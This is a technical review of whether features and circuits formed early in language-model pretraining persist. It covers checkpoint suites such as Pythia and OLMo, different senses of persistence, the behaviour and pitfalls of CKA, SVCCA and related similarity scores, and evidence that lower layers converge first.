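# Persistence of features and circuits formed early in language-model pretraining

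## What features and circuits are, and what it means for them to persist

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights step by step to improve its predictions on general text. A shorter second phase, post-training, turns the model into an assistant. Developers can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at different points in training. Researchers can compare these checkpoints to find out when an internal mechanism formed and what happened to it afterwards.

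Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues found in *PolyPythias* (2025) that in Pythia, a family of small open models, most information about grammar and word meaning appears between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of a 143,000-step run. The weights keep changing for the remaining 93% of the run. Whether structures formed early survive these changes, and whether the finished model still depends on them, matters for interpretability, the field that explains a model's behaviour by its internal workings. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues point out in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) that most research on such mechanisms examines only the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, while most deployed models undergo further training. An explanation that holds for that checkpoint may therefore not hold for the deployed model. Persistence also bears on the hope in AI safety that good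 dispositions instilled early in pretraining would have effects that later training does not erase. Lasting representations would make that hope more plausible but would not establish it.

### One sentence through a transformer

The models in question are transformers. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) run the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" through one of them, the billion-parameter Pythia-1B. The correct next word is "are", because the subject is "keys". A model that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun would get it wrong, because "cabinet" is singular.

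Pythia-1B first replaces each token with a vector of 2,048 numbers. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running total that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. The streams then pass through 16 layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a block of simple units called neurons).

An MLP neuron works at one position. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream there, passes the sum through a fixed curve that squashes most negative values to nearly zero, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. Each layer of Pythia-1B has 8,192 of these neurons. Each layer also has eight attention heads, which move information between positions. At "cabinet", for example, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of what it reads at those positions to the stream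 at "cabinet". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream a "communication channel" because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at "cabinet" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and in a trained model "are" should score higher than "is".

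To predict the matching verb, the model has to detect that "keys" is plural, carry that information three positions forward, and raise that verb's score. Yao and colleagues could account for the main channel of this process in the fully trained Pythia-1B with 18 neurons and one attention head.

A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this noun is plural". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a paper on image networks, proposed that features correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Single neurons are less suitable units because many of them respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the paper responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers can measure how far the activations at each token point along a given direction. A feature's firing pattern is the set of tokens on which it is active, together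 with how strongly it is active on each.

Finding the directions is harder. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained such dictionaries on Pythia-70M and found features for plural nouns. When they removed these features at the subject, the model produced singular verbs. Features for singular nouns had less effect, and they infer that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. A feature for one grammatical value therefore need not have a matching counterpart for the other.

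A circuit is the subset of a model's components that is enough to carry out a given task. Tigges and colleagues test a proposed circuit by running the model on one input while replacing the activations outside the circuit with those from a contrasting input, which in the cabinet example would be "The key to the cabinet". If the model still assigns "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit accounts for the behaviour. They look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance, and these circuits often contain less than 5% of the model's connections.

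Their circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Other studies use smaller components. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), the parts of a subject-verb agreement circuit in Pythia-70M are individual dictionary features, some of which detect the number of the subject and promote matching verbs. The size of the components affects whether a circuit counts as persisting. A circuit described in terms of whole MLP blocks can look unchanged even if one set of neurons within a block has taken over from another.

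### Models with public checkpoints

Research of this kind needs models with published checkpoints and preferably published training data. Researchers still mainly use *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a set of models from the research group EleutherAI. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public text in the same order. Each has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every thousand steps to the end.

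Papers usually date events in Pythia by training step. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and the full run is 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. Step 2,000 therefore comes after about 4.2 billion tokens, 1.4% of the way through training. Van der Wal and colleagues saw linguistic information appear between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which is from 2.1 to 21 billion tokens, or 0.7% to 7% of training.

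The original release has one run per model size, and a single run isn't enough to tell a regular pattern from an accident. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore trained the five smallest sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, nine more times each. (The two smallest sizes were added to the suite later.) Each new run has its own random seed, which changes both the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches. There are fifty runs including the originals, and the new ones alone supply about 7,000 checkpoints. Nearly all the runs went through similar training phases at similar steps. However, two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training loss and worse final performance, so there is a real risk of drawing a conclusion from an unusual run.

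Pythia's other weakness is that its models are small and, by present standards, briefly trained. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) excluded every Pythia model below 410 million parameters for poor performance, but much of the work on individual features uses those models because training dictionaries for them takes little compute.

The main alternative is the OLMo series from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) accompanied models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, released with their training data and thousands of checkpoints. The main pretraining phase of the 7-billion model covers about 4 trillion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), or some thirteen times Pythia's total. It ends at step 928,646, the last numbered checkpoint listed in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics,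 and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). Each step therefore covers over 4 million tokens, twice as many as in Pythia, and step 2,000 is only 0.2% of the way through. The same step number or percentage represents a different amount of training in each suite. A structure that lasts to the end of Pythia's training has persisted through 300 billion tokens, which would still be early in OLMo 2's.

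The first public checkpoint of OLMo 2 comes after a billion tokens, by which point Pythia already has ten checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) therefore uses Pythia to observe features emerging and OLMo to check whether they persist.

In *Olmo 3*, a later Ai2 release, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published checkpoints from every stage of training, including post-training, for two models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The newest suite, Olmicro, dates from 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as a successor to Pythia, in five sizes of up to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 checkpoints. Four-fifths of its layers use a recurrent mechanism instead of ordinary attention, so findings about attention heads in Pythia may have no direct counterpart in Olmicro.

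### Five senses of persistence

A structure persists if it is the same at two checkpoints, but "the same" can mean several things. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) raised a similar problem for two different models and proposed five ways their circuits might correspond, including function, position and time of development. Circuits can match in one of these ways but not another. Heads that attend to the immediately preceding token appeared at around step 1,000 across the Pythia seeds and sizes that Trott tested, but their position in the network varied.

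Part of this difficulty disappears within a single run, because the third head of layer 5 at step 143,000 is the same block of weights as at step 2,000, after more training. It still helps to distinguish five senses of persistence.

| Sense | What has to match at the two checkpoints | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Same component | The same head or neuron does the job | Score every head or neuron for the job at each checkpoint |
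| Same direction | The feature lies along the same vector in activation space | Measure the angle between the two vectors |
| Same firing pattern | The feature is active on the same tokens, about as strongly | Correlate its activations on the same text |
| Same algorithm | The same sequence of operations solves the task, whichever parts carry it out | Test each operation in the circuit separately |
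| Same causal use | The model's output depends on the structure as it did before | Remove or alter the structure and measure the output |

A feature's component, direction and firing pattern can persist after its causal use is gone. Suppose that at step 2,000 a neuron in layer 3 fires on plural nouns and writes to the residual stream along some direction, and that a head in layer 6 reads that direction at the subject and carries the information to the verb. By the end of training, the neuron might still fire on the same nouns and write along the same direction, while the head relies on a different neuron. Matching features between the two checkpoints would then show that the feature had survived, even though deleting the neuron from the final model would leave the verb unchanged.

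Training could also rotate the direction the neuron writes along and the head's reading weights with it. The angle between the old and new directions would then suggest that the feature was lost, although the same neuron still fires on the same nouns and the verb depends on it just as much. Or a neighbouring neuron could replace the first, firing on the same nouns and writing along the same direction, so that only the component changes. The algorithm can also change while the detector stays the same, for instance if the head at first carried the number of the nearest noun and later that of the subject.

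Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds. When one model's feature dictionary was applied to both models on the same text, the average correlation between firing strengths was between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the place in the network. Rotating to align the two activation spaces raised it to between 0.25 and 0.44, so differences in direction explained a good part of the mismatch, though far from all of it. Models with different seeds are an extreme case because they start from unrelated random weights. Two checkpoints of one run share a history, so their directions may differ much less.

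A feature can also fire without the model using it. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that in Pythia-70M, more features fire on plural nouns than affect the verb when altered. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) therefore first matches features across seven Pythia checkpoints, then separately removes the lasting ones to test whether the model depends on them.

Causal use is the most demanding sense to establish, because recordings of activations cannot settle it and the researcher has to intervene. Yao and colleagues give it a number. They begin with the agreement gap, *G*, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the correct verb and that of the wrong one. They then ablate a component, in this case by replacing its activations with their average over many sentences, and measure the gap again as *G′*. The component's necessity is

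(*G* − *G′*) / *G*

At the end of training, Pythia-1B has a gap of 3.48. If ablating a head cut this to 0.70, the head's necessity would be 80%. A second measure, sufficiency, is how far the prediction shifts towards "is" when only that component receives its activations from the singular sentence. A low necessity score can understate a component's role, because models can compensate for a missing part, an effect Tigges and colleagues call self-repair.

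The real history of agreement in Pythia-1B is as mixed as the invented one. The model gets 99% of test pairs right at step 2,000 and 95% at the end of training. Yao and colleagues counted 21 neurons at the subject as the core of the circuit at step 18,000, and 18 of them still belonged to it at the final checkpoint. Two attention heads carry the information early in training, but a different one carries it later.

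Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from measuring different senses of persistence. Tigges and colleagues stress consistency and Yao and colleagues stress reorganisation, but both can be right. The consistency is in the algorithm, which Tigges and colleagues tested in detail on one task, choosing the right name at the end of a sentence about two people. They also saw individual heads drop out and others replace them.

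## Similarity scores between checkpoints: how CKA and SVCCA work and when they mislead

The quickest way to compare two checkpoints is to run both on the same text, record one layer's activations in each, and compute a single similarity score. Researchers can do this without assuming which features the layer contains, and can repeat it for every layer and checkpoint in a run. The usual scores are SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) and CKA (centred kernel alignment). Much of the evidence that layers near the input settle before layers near the output comes from these scores.

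Of the five senses of persistence, CKA and SVCCA come closest to measuring the firing-pattern sense, though neither matches it exactly. Both are high when a layer as a whole responds to the same tokens in the same ways. Neither changes if two neurons swap places or the entire activation space rotates, so a high score cannot show that the same component or direction has survived. Each score also gives some parts of the layer more weight than others, which causes many of its failures.

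### From two tables of activations to one score

Suppose the layer has *p* neurons and the text has *n* tokens. The first checkpoint's activations form an *n* × *p* table *X*, with one row per token and one column per neuron. The second checkpoint's activations form a table *Y* of the same shape, with the tokens in the same order. The researcher first subtracts each column's mean from that column.

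Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the columns of *X* and a weighted sum of the columns of *Y* that correlate as strongly as possible across the tokens. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until it has *p* correlations. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, show how to get all of them in one step. If *A* and *B* are the covariance matrices of *X* and *Y*, and *C* is the covariance between the two tables, the correlations are the singular values of

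*A*⁻¹ᐟ² *C* *B*⁻¹ᐟ²

The two outer factors rescale each table so that every direction has the same variance. Mean CCA, the simplest summary, is the average of the *p* correlations.

Because of that rescaling, mean CCA stays the same under any invertible linear map. Training could rotate the activations, stretch some directions and shrink others, and the score would still be 1. This is arguably desirable, since the next layer's weights could compensate for any such map, just as they can for a rotation.

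The drawback is that CCA needs many tokens. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proved that any score with this invariance gives the same result for all full-rank representations that have at least as many neurons as examples. Suppose the text has 100 tokens and the layer has several hundred neurons. Weighted sums of the neurons can then generally produce any pattern of values over the 100 tokens, at either checkpoint. CCA can match every pattern in *X* with an identical one in *Y*, so all the correlations are 1, even if one of the checkpoints is untrained. In Pythia-1B, whose residual stream has 2,048 numbers, a single training sequence of 2,048 tokens would be too short for CCA to distinguish checkpoints. Using more text fixes this, which is easy to do for a language model.

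Before applying CCA, SVCCA reduces each table to its top principal components, the directions that explain the most variance. It keeps enough components to reach a cut-off, usually 99% of the variance, then averages the canonical correlations between the reduced tables. This removes low-variance directions that may be noise, but it makes the result depend on the cut-off.

Morcos and colleagues based another remedy on how correlations change during training. In image classifiers and small recurrent language models, they compared a layer at each step with the same layer at the end. Many of the canonical correlations kept changing long after the network's performance levelled off. They then picked the 100 directions that agreed most between an early step and the midpoint of training, and the 100 that agreed least. The first group stayed correlated with the layer for the rest of training, while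 the second quickly became less so. They concluded that the network has learned what the task requires by the midpoint and that the drifting directions are noise.

This is evidence of persistence, but only over the second half of training, because the researchers chose the stable directions based on agreement up to the midpoint. The conclusion about noise would be more secure if removing the drifting directions had left performance intact.

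Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) follows from this experiment. It averages the canonical correlations, weighting each by how much of the original activations in *X* its direction accounts for. In an artificial test with known signal and noise, the unweighted mean underestimated the shared structure as the number of noise dimensions grew. PWCCA was largely unaffected, and SVCCA was affected less than the unweighted mean but more than PWCCA.

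Linear CKA starts from the tokens instead of the neurons. The dot product of two rows of *X* measures how similar two tokens are at the first checkpoint. The dot products for all pairs of tokens form an *n* × *n* matrix, and *Y* gives a second one. CKA treats these two matrices as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Kornblith and colleagues show that this is equal to

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

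where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating either table or multiplying all of it by one number changes nothing. Stretching a single direction does change the score, unlike in CCA. Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite both scores in terms of principal components. The squared version of CCA adds up the overlaps between every component of *X* and every component of *Y*. CKA adds up the same overlaps but multiplies each by the variance of both components. It is therefore a CCA in which strong directions count for far more than weak ones.

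### The same change scored five ways

Suppose a model has two features at one checkpoint, and by a later checkpoint training has kept the strong one and replaced the weak one. The strong feature has strength 3 (its standard deviation across tokens), the old and new weak features each have strength 1, and all three are uncorrelated.

Up to a common factor, *Y*ᵀ*X* has a single non-zero entry, 3 × 3 = 9, so the numerator of CKA is 9² = 81. *X*ᵀ*X* and *Y*ᵀ*Y* each have the non-zero entries 9 and 1, so each has size √82. CKA is therefore 81/82, or about 0.99, although half of the features are gone. CCA finds one correlation of 1 and one of 0, so its mean is 0.5. PWCCA weights these correlations 3 to 1, which gives 0.75. The shared feature explains 90% of the variance, so SVCCA with a 99% cut-off keeps both features and gives 0.5. With a 90% cut-off, it drops the weak feature and gives 1.0.

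Now suppose both features survive but swap strengths, so the feature of strength 3 falls to 1 and the other rises to 3. CCA gives a perfect score, but CKA falls to 18/82, or about 0.22.

| Score | Changes that leave it the same | Weak feature replaced | Both kept, strengths swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| SVCCA, 99% cut-off | Rotation and uniform scaling; other linear maps only if the retained subspace stays the same | 0.5 | 1.0 |
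| SVCCA, 90% cut-off | The same | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| PWCCA | Uniform scaling | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | 0.99 | 0.22 |

These numbers are all correct, but CKA measures the dominant geometry of the layer, while CCA measures which patterns can be read out of the layer at all. CKA is therefore unreliable for checking whether a faint feature from step 2,000 is still there at the end of training.

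### Tests against known answers

To choose between scores, researchers need cases where they already know which representations are alike. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design from different random seeds. For each layer of one network, they checked which layer of another network scored as most similar. The correct match is the layer at the same depth, and CKA identified it 99.3% of the time. PWCCA was correct 11.1% of the time, about what guessing among nine layers would give, and two versions of SVCCA were correct 9.9% and 15.1% of the time.

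This result did much to make CKA the standard choice, but it does not carry over to transformers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten translation models, using 75,804 tokens and four measuring points within each layer. All the scores did well. Depending on the measuring point, PWCCA was right 87% to 96% of the time and linear CKA 74% to 96%. CKA did worst on the residual stream, where it scored 73.6% against 95.2% for a version of CCA. The original test therefore gives no reason to prefer linear CKA for transformers, the models used in most research on persistence.

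Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether the scores are sensitive only to changes that matter. They worked mainly with BERT, an early transformer for language. They first compared models that differed only in their random seed. PWCCA rated layer 7 of one model as less similar to layer 7 of the other than to any layer of its own model, so the seed affected the score more than large differences in depth did. CKA still distinguished layers at different depths.

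CKA failed the second test. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest, and trained a simple classifier on the remaining components to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They counted the damage as detectable once the reduced layer's similarity to the original fell below the similarity between layers from two different seeds. CKA did not reach that point until 97% of the components were gone, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). PWCCA reached it after about 55% of the components were gone, when accuracy was 75%.

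They also tried an older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the remaining squared differences. It reached the threshold at about 85% of the components and an accuracy of 70%. Strong directions dominate it less than they dominate CKA. In the example with the replaced feature, the Procrustes distance is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2.

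Ding and colleagues then built larger collections of models and used rank correlation to measure how well each score's ranking of differences matched the ranking of differences in behaviour. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| What varied between the models | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Sentiment classifier | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
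| Seed and number of deleted components | Sentiment classifier | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA tracks large differences, such as those between an early and a late layer, at least as well as the other two scores. It does worse than they do on subtler differences, and in the last two rows no score is much use. Two late checkpoints of one run are likely to differ subtly, so the lower rows are probably the better guide for comparing them.

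CKA can also understate how much a single model changes with further training. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) followed an image-labelling network as it learned new classes, and compared CKA with a test of function called stitching, which joins the early layers of one version to the later layers of another and measures how well the hybrid works. Both methods showed that the first four layers had barely changed. In the later part of the network, CKA showed only a minor drift with two of the training methods, but stitching showed severe damage. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also found that CKA can differ substantially from stitching on other image networks, and adds that CKA's numerical values have no intuitive meaning.

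### Outliers and very large activations

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how linear CKA changes when some of the data points move together in one direction. They generated 20,000 points in two separate clusters and compared them with a copy in which one cluster had shifted. CKA quickly dropped below 0.2, even though the clusters were still separate and neither had changed internally. In the last hidden layer of an image classifier, shifting one class of images drove CKA towards 0, although a single linear classifier could still classify both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving just one point among 10,000 had the same effect on CKA if the point moved far enough.

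They then retrained a network to produce whatever CKA values they wanted between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy barely moved from its original 85.9%. They also produced similarity maps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a carrot. This took deliberate optimisation, and nothing in ordinary training pushes CKA towards chosen values. But it shows that a network's behaviour can't in general be inferred from its CKA values.

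They also compared a network trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels, and an untrained one. CKA between the networks' early layers was fairly high, although the filters in those layers looked nothing alike. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the effect evidently varies with the network and the data. Checkpoint studies can easily control for it, because suites such as Pythia include a checkpoint from before training. If a layer at step 2,000 resembles the final layer no more than the untrained layer does, early learning doesn't account for the similarity.

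In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values far larger than the rest, often on the first token of a text. These values can distort CKA by making one principal component explain nearly all of a layer's variance. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) show in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* that CKA then mostly measures whether that component matches, and the rest of the layer has little effect on the score. They studied image networks, and in very wide or deep ones, long runs of layers looked almost identical under CKA. When they removed the first component, most of the similarity disappeared. Although these were not language models, the algebra is the same for any layer.

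To extend the earlier example, suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated features, one of strength 30 and 99 of strength 1. If training replaces all 99 weak features and keeps the strong one, CKA is 0.9999 and mean CCA is 0.01. Now suppose that all 100 features start at strength 1 and survive, but one grows to strength 30 during training. CKA is then 0.11 and mean CCA is 1.0. A sharp fall in CKA partway through pretraining could therefore mean that a single coordinate has grown very large while nothing else has changed. Researchers can check for this by recomputing the score without the largest components or without the tokens on which they occur.

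### Too few tokens

CKA does not become trivially perfect when neurons outnumber tokens, but it does become inflated. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared tables of random numbers that had nothing to do with each other. As they added columns to one of the tables, standard CKA climbed towards its maximum. They also give an approximate formula for the value to expect by chance, which for two tables of equal width comes to

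*p* / (*p* + *n* + 1)

For a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, this baseline is 0.50 with one sequence of 2,048 tokens and 0.09 with ten such sequences. Real activations are not random numbers spread evenly over all directions, so the actual baseline will differ, but it may still be well above zero when the sample is small.

Much of the inflation comes from each token's similarity with itself, so debiased CKA sets those entries to zero and adjusts the formula to match. In experiments by Murphy and colleagues, debiased CKA correctly gave values near 0 for unrelated data. They also recommend a control with shuffled data. When they compared an image network with recordings of brain activity, standard CKA hardly changed after they scrambled which image went with which recording. Nguyen and colleagues use the same correction to compute CKA in small batches, so that the result does not depend on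 batch size.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn the shuffling control into a general method. They shuffle the order of the examples in one table, recompute the score, and repeat this 200 times. They then rescale the real score so that 0 is the level that shuffled scores exceed only 5% of the time and 1 is still a perfect match. If the researcher reports the best match among many pairs of layers, each shuffled run has to include the same search, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

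Calibrating the similarity scores weakened some of the evidence for a well-known claim that language and vision models become more alike as they grow more capable. Linear CKA between the two kinds of model had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a different kind of score, which counts how many of an example's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models and ignores the distances.

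Much of the inflation that Gröger and colleagues found came from comparing models of different widths and depths. Two checkpoints from one run have the same width and layers, so with a fixed number of tokens the chance level should stay roughly constant. It will still shift somewhat, because training changes how the variance is spread across directions. A trend over training is therefore safer to interpret than the absolute values. Shuffling also assumes that examples are interchangeable, which tokens from the same passage are not, so it has to account for the grouping by passage.

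### What users of the scores reply

Davari and colleagues say that they do not mean to discredit linear CKA, and that the changes they constructed will never arise in many applications. They urge caution mainly when the researcher does not know or control how a model was trained. That concern applies less to comparisons within one documented pretraining run.

Kornblith and colleagues defend the extra weight CKA gives to strong directions, arguing that gradient descent learns along them first, at least in simple networks, and that networks trained from different seeds agree on them. A score that weights every direction equally counts a match in the noise as much as a match in the main structure. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making models forget, also defends CKA. It proves that rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations leaves the score unchanged and that slightly stretching them changes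 it only slightly, so random variation in training should not affect it much. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024), which tracks representations over training, adopts linear CKA as a robust and popular choice.

These arguments justify using CKA to measure a layer's main structure, but they do not resolve the problem shown by Ding and colleagues' deletion test. In that test, removing some components barely changed the CKA score, even though they carried information that a classifier needed.

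The broadest benchmark so far, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), mildly favours CKA for language models. It tests 24 measures in six ways on graph, language and vision models. For example, the tests check whether a measure can distinguish models trained on correct labels from those trained on random labels, or distinguish models that rely on different cues in the data. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. SVCCA did not stand out in any of the three. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the related distance correlation for language models.

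Although CKA ranked first, its correlation with differences in the models' predictions was only 0.48 for BERT on film reviews, and its correlation with differences in accuracy on that task was close to zero. The tests all use classifiers, almost always their last hidden layer, and none compares checkpoints from one run. They also show that two Procrustes distances that differ only in how they scale the activations beforehand pick up different properties of the models.

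No single score is generally accepted. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) found that no score had consistently performed best in earlier comparisons, and research in 2026 has shifted towards working out what each score measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the meaning of a rising score depends on which relations between examples the score compares, and that a rise does not mean two representations are converging in every respect.

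### Reading a score between two checkpoints

Suppose a study reports a CKA of 0.95 between a layer's activations at step 2,000 and at the end of training. If the study used far more tokens than neurons, corrected for bias, and found a much lower value for the untrained checkpoint, it is reasonable to conclude that the layer's strongest directions already separated the tokens at step 2,000 much as they do at the end. If one component explains most of the variance, the conclusion covers only that component. In either case, it does not extend to weak features, and a feature such as "plural noun" may be weak compared with, say, token position.

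A high mean CCA on enough tokens supports the stronger claim that a linear readout could extract nearly all the same information from the layer at either checkpoint, though perhaps with different weights. Even a perfect score would not show that the model uses this information to compute its output.

A low score is harder to interpret. If CKA is low and CCA is high, the layer has probably kept its content but changed the relative strengths of its directions, or acquired a few very large activations. If mean CCA is low and CKA is high, the strong directions have survived, and the rest may be lost features or drifting noise. If both are low, much of the layer has changed, but a particular feature may still have survived. In the example with 100 features, mean CCA was 0.01 even though one feature had survived perfectly, and that might be the only feature in the layer that a given circuit depends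 on.

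## Activation comparisons: whether lower layers settle first

Bottom-up convergence is the finding that layers near a network's input reach their final state before layers near its output. If this held strictly for language models, features formed early in training would be more likely to survive in low layers than in high ones. Most of the evidence consists of similarity scores between each checkpoint and the final one, so it mainly concerns persistence in the firing-pattern sense, and whole layers rather than single features.

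### Image networks and freeze training

The claim goes back to Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), whose paper *SVCCA* introduced the score of that name. They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One was a plain convolutional network and the other a residual network, in which each block adds its output to a running total, much as in a transformer. They compared every layer at many points in training with every layer of the finished network. Layers closer to the input approached their final representations first, "with the exception of the very top layers". A classifier's top layer has to reproduce the labels, which may fix its representation early regardless of the layers below it.

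If the lower layers settle early, training them further should be unnecessary. Raghu and colleagues tested this with freeze training, which stops updating the layers one after another, starting at the bottom. In a network with *L* layers, layer *i* stops changing after a fraction *i*/*L* of the training time. With ten layers, the first would stop after 10% of training and the fifth halfway through. If all ten layers need the same amount of computation, this schedule saves 45% of the computation for gradients and updates. Averaged over ten runs, both image networks generalised better with freezing than without.

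Freeze training is an intervention, so it can show that the early version of a lower layer is good enough for the rest of the network to build on, which a similarity curve cannot show. It does not show that the layer would have stayed the same if it had not been frozen. Raghu and colleagues compare the benefit of freezing to that of early stopping, which suggests that the lower layers would otherwise have kept changing in ways that slightly harmed the network.

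### Recurrent language models

Morcos and colleagues looked for the same order in LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a state forward. They trained LSTM language models on two standard text datasets and used projection-weighted CCA to compare each layer during training with the same layer at the end of training. The lower layers converged first in shallow networks and in a deeper one, but the deeper network's result changed noticeably when they used an unweighted average of the correlations instead of a weighted one.

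A plain average gives the drifting directions they had found in such layers as much weight as the stable ones. The bottom-up order in their LSTMs therefore holds for the directions that account for most of the activations, but may not hold for the rest.

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found that the lower layer of a two-layer LSTM converged slightly after the upper one. They trained the model on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia for 50 passes through the data. Raghu and colleagues had seen the usual order, with lower layers converging first, in a five-layer LSTM. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the difference comes from their much larger training set. They made their first comparison only after a full pass through that set, by which time much of the convergence may already have happened. An order is also harder to see with only two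 layers.

Saphra and Lopez also trained separate networks to predict the next word's part of speech, its semantic class or the topic of the article, and measured how similar the language model was to each. In the lower layer, the similarity to all of them fell at first and rose later. Saphra and Lopez infer that the layer first learns simple properties that would help with any of these tasks, and that training breaks down this structure before the layer converges on a new one. The word embeddings also resembled those of the other networks at first, then became more specialised. The evidence is indirect and comes from one small model, but it suggests that the first structure to form in that model's lower layer did not last.

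### Pythia's layers and their final state

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, tested the claim on five Pythia transformers with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They applied linear CKA to the vectors that each attention block and each MLP adds to the residual stream. At every size, earlier layers approached their final state sooner than later ones.

They also found that larger models converged earlier. After 20% of training, the average CKA with the final checkpoint was 0.8 for the MLPs and 0.7 for the attention blocks of the largest model, but around 0.5 in the two smallest models. The later layers account for most of this gap. Many of them converged early in the large models, but in the small ones they reached their final state only towards the end of training.

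In one analysis, Diehl Martinez and colleagues define early convergence as a CKA of at least 0.45 within the first 10% of training. This is a lenient standard, given that *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured an average CKA of 0.86 between different untrained language models.

A stricter test gives less impressive results. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) introduces a dictionary method that needs no trained encoder. The method goes through a body of text and tries to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few activations already in the dictionary. If the error is too large, it adds the new activation to the dictionary, labelled with the text and token that produced it. These labels allow the dictionaries of two checkpoints to be compared directly, even if the activation space has rotated. The similarity score is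 the number of entries the two dictionaries share, divided by the number of distinct entries across both. Two dictionaries of 1,000 entries with 800 in common would score 800/1,200, or 0.67.

Leask and colleagues built such dictionaries every 10,000 steps for all but the last layer of Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The first two layers reached a score of 1 against the final checkpoint, but only in the last third of training. No other layer reached 1 before the end, and at the second-to-last checkpoint the score was lower for each successive layer.

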